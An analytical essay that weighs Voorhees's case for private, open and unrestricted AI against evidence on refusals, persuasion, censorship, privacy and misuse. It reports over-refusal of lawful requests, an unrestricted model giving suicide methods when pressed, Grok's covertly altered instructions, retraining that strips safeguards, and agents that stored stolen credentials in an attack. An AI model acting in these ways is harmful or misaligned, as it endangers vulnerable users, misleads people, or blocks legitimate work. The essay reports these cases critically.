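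An earlier measure, President Trump's order of July 2025, did concern opinions. It told federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". The order covers the government's own purchases, not what companies sell to the public. But a company that wants federal contracts and would rather maintain one model than two has a reason to make the model everyone uses meet those standards.

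Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is harder to reconcile with Voorhees's argument. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures.

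The dispute was about using Claude to analyse information on Americans, not about handing over what Claude's users had typed. Still, Anthropic, which Voorhees accuses of spying, gave up government business to keep its model out of a surveillance programme. The government tried to punish this refusal, which supports his remark that the government is the most powerful adversary. One principled company also offers limited protection, as OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, though it said that its terms also excluded mass domestic surveillance.

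### Are refusals falling?

Voorhees had a good case when he complained of paternalistic censorship in May 2024. That February, The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, had published a test of six chatbots, which refused more than 40% of 140 prompts asking for lawful but controversial material. Some refusals also favoured one side. Every chatbot declined to write a post opposing transgender women's participation in women's sports tournaments, while most would write one supporting it. A refusal that depends on the opinion requested is much better evidence of steering than a general reluctance to discuss the subject. Google took the second approach to elections that year, stopping Gemini from answering many questions about them.

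When the think tank repeated its test in 2025, refusals had fallen sharply. That November, Anthropic tested several models with 1,350 pairs of requests for help, each pair written from opposing political viewpoints. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused about 3% and Claude Opus 4.1 about 5%. Those figures can't be compared with the think tank's 40%, because the prompts were different and Anthropic was partly evaluating its own models. But both tests suggest that leading apps now refuse less often, and Voorhees's description of them is out of date.

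Refusals also vary by company. El Touny reports that Microsoft's Copilot refused to summarize published material about Lavender, an Israeli military AI system, citing blocked content, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all produced summaries. This is only one person's experience, but it is evidence against the idea that the companies share a single list of forbidden thoughts. El Touny's explanation, that the companies are afraid of lawsuits and bad publicity, fits better. People whose employer provides only Copilot are less free to try another chatbot.

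### Capacity and control

A chatbot that answers everything could still influence people more than one that refuses. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, published by Hackenburg and colleagues in Science in 2025, measured how much chatbots can change people's political views. The study tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale, talked with a model instructed to persuade them, then rated it again. The researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

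Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. The most persuasive combination moved opinions by about 16 points on average, and by 26 points among people who had disagreed at first. It worked largely by filling the conversation with factual claims, many of them wrong. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the conversations that the researchers followed up, over a third of the effect remained after a month.

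Tailoring arguments to what the model knew about a person made them less than one point more persuasive, which complicates Voorhees's story. If that holds outside the experiment, a company could sway users without detailed personal data, and deleting such data wouldn't stop it. Private inference would hide their prompts, but users would be just as exposed to a slanted model. The researchers also made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as a leading closed one, so large companies aren't the only ones that can build persuasive models.

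A model can influence people without openly arguing. In a 2023 study, Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant whose suggestions the researchers had biased towards one answer. They were about twice as likely as those writing alone to produce text that supported that answer, and more likely to say afterwards that they agreed with it. Most did not notice the bias. The study is the closest experimental support for Voorhees's worry about people who think with the help of AI.

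The researchers in both studies told the model which side to take. Their results show that a company could shift opinion, but not that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic is trying to. Companies may also slant a model without meaning to, through the text they train it on or the answers their human raters prefer.

The clearest evidence of deliberate control comes from Elon Musk's company xAI. In May 2025 its chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, including some about baseball. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's standing instructions. One person with the right access had altered what the chatbot told people all over the world. Users noticed quickly because the topic was so out of place, but a slight tilt in answers to questions about South Africa would have been much harder to spot. In July, users found that a new version of Grok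 was searching for Musk's own posts before answering some controversial questions, and xAI changed the instructions again.

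## Must AI be open and unrestricted to protect free thought?

Voorhees's remedy combines privacy, open weights and freedom from restrictions. A conversation is private if only the user can read it, and a model is unrestricted if it answers whatever people ask. Venice advertises the three together, but each can exist without the others.

OpenAI does not keep eligible business customers' prompts after answering them, but its leading models are closed and refuse some requests. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, publishes its models' weights, but its own app stores conversations on servers in China and avoids discussing the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Criminals sell chatbots, under names such as WormGPT, that answer almost anything, but buyers cannot inspect the model or stop the seller from reading their prompts.

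People can get all three by running an altered model at home. Eric Hartford, a former Microsoft engineer, retrains open-weight models to stop refusing and publishes the results under the name Dolphin. "It's my computer, it should do what I want," he wrote in 2023, as quoted in 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI*. This is a good argument for someone who owns the computer, but a weaker one for Venice's customers, who use computers they don't own.

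### What private inference at the big laboratories would fix

Sam Altman announced on 25 November 2026 that OpenAI was testing private inference with a small group of business customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the employee leading the work called it a first step towards "private intelligence for everyone", but OpenAI has given no date for general release. The test does not yet include ordinary ChatGPT users, whose conversations Voorhees worries about most.

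OpenAI still intends to look for misuse. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes software that searches for patterns across a customer's conversations and reports only the type and severity of any risk it finds. Staff can't read the text, even when the software flags it. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because the law requires it to report them. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that preventing misuse need not require broad access to what users write.

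Under this arrangement, OpenAI could penalize a customer over a conversation no employee has read. The customer can appeal but may have to show OpenAI the conversation. The arrangement is much better than letting staff read everything, though Voorhees would presumably still object to software judging what people ask.

Private inference can also help a company keep its model secret. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that protected hardware can hide the user's text, the model's weights, or both. It suggests that developers of dangerous models might hide the weights even from themselves. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, welcomes both effects because nobody can subpoena the user's questions from the company and the weights are harder to steal.

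Users can check such a system by inspecting the software that handles their prompts. They don't need access to the weights, so privacy doesn't require an open-weight model. *OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open-source prototype that allows this check on Intel and NVIDIA hardware anyone can buy.

Extending private inference to all ChatGPT users would answer most of Voorhees's complaint about storage, though a government might order OpenAI to redesign its software so that it could read the text. Private inference wouldn't reduce refusals, and it wouldn't have helped the foreigners whom the US government cut off from Anthropic's Fable in June.

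### Competition and legal protection

Competition has already improved privacy for some customers. In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping conversations with its strongest models for 30 days, even for businesses that had negotiated zero retention. In August the company wrote that the rule could "pose real risks to our business success" but was essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI announced a zero-retention alternative the following week.

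Less than two weeks later, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a scheme of its own. Logs stay in the customer's own cloud storage, and eligible customers were to have zero retention on Fable until the scheme was ready. Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that the scheme entered public beta in November and that Anthropic's staff cannot review the conversations. Anthropic had developed it with more than 100 customers, so work on it probably began before OpenAI's announcement. Still, two closed companies were competing to offer privacy, which Voorhees's account of the industry gives little reason to expect.

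Those customers were large businesses that could take their money elsewhere. People using a free chatbot have less bargaining power, and many of them don't know what the company keeps. Rules that let users carry their chat history to a rival would help, as would antitrust enforcement against exclusive deals. But competition can't protect users from a new law or any other demand that applies to every company at once.

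A legislature could instead protect the conversations themselves. Altman proposed in 2025 that conversations with an AI should have something like the confidentiality of those with a lawyer or doctor. Such a privilege, unlike private inference, might have kept prosecutors from reading the reports that Bradley Heppner prepared with Claude.

Voorhees argues that data is safe only if nobody collects it. "Zero knowledge is the best knowledge," he told Chris. He is plainly right about thieves, since the attackers Dragos caught copying prompts were already breaking the law. He is also right that a later government can repeal a privilege. But governments can also ban private AI, as he expects them to, and its users would then need courts and legislatures to defend it. Keeping less data and protecting it by law works better than doing either alone.

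Neither remedy gives people a model that nobody can take away. Only open weights do that, which is the best reason to think Voorhees's remedy is necessary. The open model has to be good enough that people could manage if they lost access to the closed ones. It doesn't have to be unrestricted when the developer publishes it, or be the model most people use.

### Who makes the open models?

The best open-weight models are now Chinese, and Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 political questions. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3%. The answers the Chinese models did give tended to be shorter and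 less accurate.

The models in that study are now old, but newer ones have had similar problems. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested. Later that year it found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English. The center belongs to a government that wants American AI to win, so its choice of questions deserves scrutiny. Still, someone who tested Kimi only in English would have missed much of the censorship.

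Because the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model are public, other people can try to remove its censorship. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity had experts list about 300 topics censored in China and retrained R1 to discuss them. Rager and colleagues then tested a version of the retrained model in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025). The retraining worked well in the uncompressed model, but refusals matching the Chinese Communist Party's line returned when they compressed it. People who run models at home usually use compressed versions, because the full ones don't fit on their machines.

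Refusals are also the easiest form of censorship to find. A model that describes a protest but leaves out the shootings gives no sign that anything is missing, and whoever retrains it has to know what to look for.

Voorhees's remedy also depends on companies continuing to publish their models. In 2025 he named Meta as a source of large base models for Venice. A few months later Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released openly. Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the most widely used open-weight families, kept its largest model of 2025 closed. If the Chinese developers stopped publishing, by choice or on Beijing's orders, nobody could recall the existing copies, but they would fall further behind each month, and few outsiders could afford to train a replacement.

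Switzerland's public universities and its national supercomputing centre released one possible replacement, Apertus, in September 2025, with its training data and code as well as its weights. Apertus is far weaker than the leading models but more open than most of what Venice offers. It is an awkward option for Voorhees, who wants to separate mind from state, because a state largely paid for it.

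### Can speech with a machine have a victim?

The strongest objection to unrestricted AI is that it will help people hurt others. Voorhees told Chris that speech with a machine "cannot be unethical, because there is no victim". He argued that if someone later uses the output to commit a crime, the wrongful act is the crime. He added that this possibility doesn't justify limiting speech with a machine any more than it justifies limiting speech with a pencil. He has also compared AI to a search engine, which finds distasteful material for anyone who asks.

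This reasoning resembles John Stuart Mill's principle that society may restrain people only to prevent harm to others. It protects valuable work, since a novelist needs to be able to write a convincing murderer and a historian needs to be able to read Nazi propaganda. In the 1990s, governments objected to strong encryption because criminals would use it. Criminals did use it, but most democracies decided that everyone else's privacy outweighed that harm.

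Yet Venice generates images, and making a sexual image of a real woman without her consent wrongs her even if the maker never shows it to anyone. In 2025 Britain passed a law making it a crime to create such images in England and Wales. Venice keeps some safeguards against illegal activity, which would be hard to justify if creating content could never be wrong.

The pencil comparison fails when the machine contributes skill, since a pencil can't write a program that its owner doesn't understand. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that its Astra model, if suitably equipped, could find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to use them against many well-defended systems, all without human direction. A model this capable also differs from encryption, which can hide an attacker's plans, because it could carry out much of the attack.

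A search engine is a closer comparison, because much of what an AI model tells people is already online. Whether the model's help matters depends on how much it adds to what a determined person could find. Voorhees's argument is strong for most offensive opinions and most textbook chemistry, but weaker when finding the facts isn't the hard part and expert help correcting each mistake could make an incompetent attacker capable.

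### Evidence of misuse

In 2025 researchers at Certo, a company that sells phone security software, tested Venice and reported that it would write convincing phishing emails and malicious software, including spyware for Android phones. They said members of hacking forums were recommending it, and that at $18 a month it cost far less than specialized criminal chatbots. Certo did not show that anyone had used this material to attack a victim, and the company benefits from public alarm about spyware.

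In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. It attributed the lower cost of these attacks largely to the wide availability of hacking frameworks, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). API resellers sell access to models, often closed ones, through a programming interface. Banning open weights would therefore not have stopped attackers who were buying access to closed models illicitly.

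The NCSC also said that the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness and that their tools gave them no capability a typical attacker lacked. Voorhees could cite this in his defence, but the same methods are more dangerous when attackers can quickly try them on many more targets. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly judges that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals but very likely to make attackers faster and more efficient.

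The second International AI Safety Report, written by an international panel of experts and published in February 2026, credited open-weight models with helping researchers and people with fewer resources. It also warned that developers cannot recall a published model, that others can remove its safeguards more easily, and that people can use it where nobody is monitoring. Voorhees values features close to these, but a model that governments cannot take away from dissidents also stays available to fraudsters, even if its developer wants to withdraw it.

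The panel noted that several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Punishing the criminal afterwards is a poor substitute for preventing harm on that scale. A developer can reduce the danger without keeping the weights secret. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed material relevant to biological weapons from a model's training data, and the model then resisted extensive attempts to teach it the subject. It could still use such information if someone supplied it in the prompt. Such a model would be open but not completely unrestricted, and almost nobody's freedom of thought would suffer.

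### Vulnerable users and agents

An unrestricted model can also harm the person using it. In 2023 a reporter for 404 Media asked one of Hartford's models about suicide. It first offered a warning and a hotline number, but described methods when the reporter insisted. ChatGPT declined to answer. Voorhees could reply that an adult is free to read about suicide in a library. That argument holds for a researcher or a novelist, but someone in a crisis may be unable to use that freedom well, and a website can't always tell an adult from a child.

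Centralized control does not reliably protect such people. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. That October, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is more than a million people a week at 800 million users. OpenAI could make that estimate only because it had the ability to analyse their conversations. A service that cannot read its users' prompts would have to build any help for these users into the model, and a developer like Hartford can remove it.

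The no-victim argument hardly applies to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that each have their own computer and work across the apps a user connects. Voorhees told Chris that he wants agents to manage people's communications and billing disputes, and that they will shift power from institutions to individuals. But an instruction to an agent can empty a bank account with no further human action. Pogorelec describes an attack on about 50 organizations in which one AI agent assigned tasks to others and saved stolen login details for later sessions.

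Voorhees could answer that whoever sends the agent is responsible for what it does, just as a driver is responsible for a car. That is sensible, but on this view an agent is a powerful tool rather than speech, and societies regulate such tools, for example by licensing drivers and requiring brakes. His argument for leaving conversations unrestricted therefore doesn't extend to agents.

### Do safety rules protect the leading companies?

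Voorhees has long suspected that licensing AI would favour those already in power, and in September 2026 several European companies made a similar accusation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged leading developers to slow down and asked for an antitrust exemption so that they could develop safety measures together. The French developer Mistral responded that some incumbents were "pushing for regulation designed to favour them over competitors" (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026, *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown*). Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the American safety debate a cover for his rivals' "negligence" (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*).

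Mistral wants to catch up with Anthropic, so it has as much to gain from this argument as Anthropic has from the opposite one. The charge is still plausible, because the leaders keep their lead if every developer slows down by the same amount. Kristian Kersting, a German professor of AI, objected that a few large companies would decide what counts as dangerous and choose their own inspectors. Ben Brooks of the German start-up Black Forest Labs warned that arbitrary thresholds would discourage open development near the frontier.

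But a rule can favour Anthropic and also prevent real harm. The NCSC, which sells no AI models, published a further warning in December 2026, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Legislators can reduce the risk of entrenchment by basing rules on what a model can do, not on who built it, and by letting independent bodies test models. Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. He rejected the slowdown but, as Loeve and colleagues report, endorsed Amodei's proposal to place independent evaluators inside AI companies.
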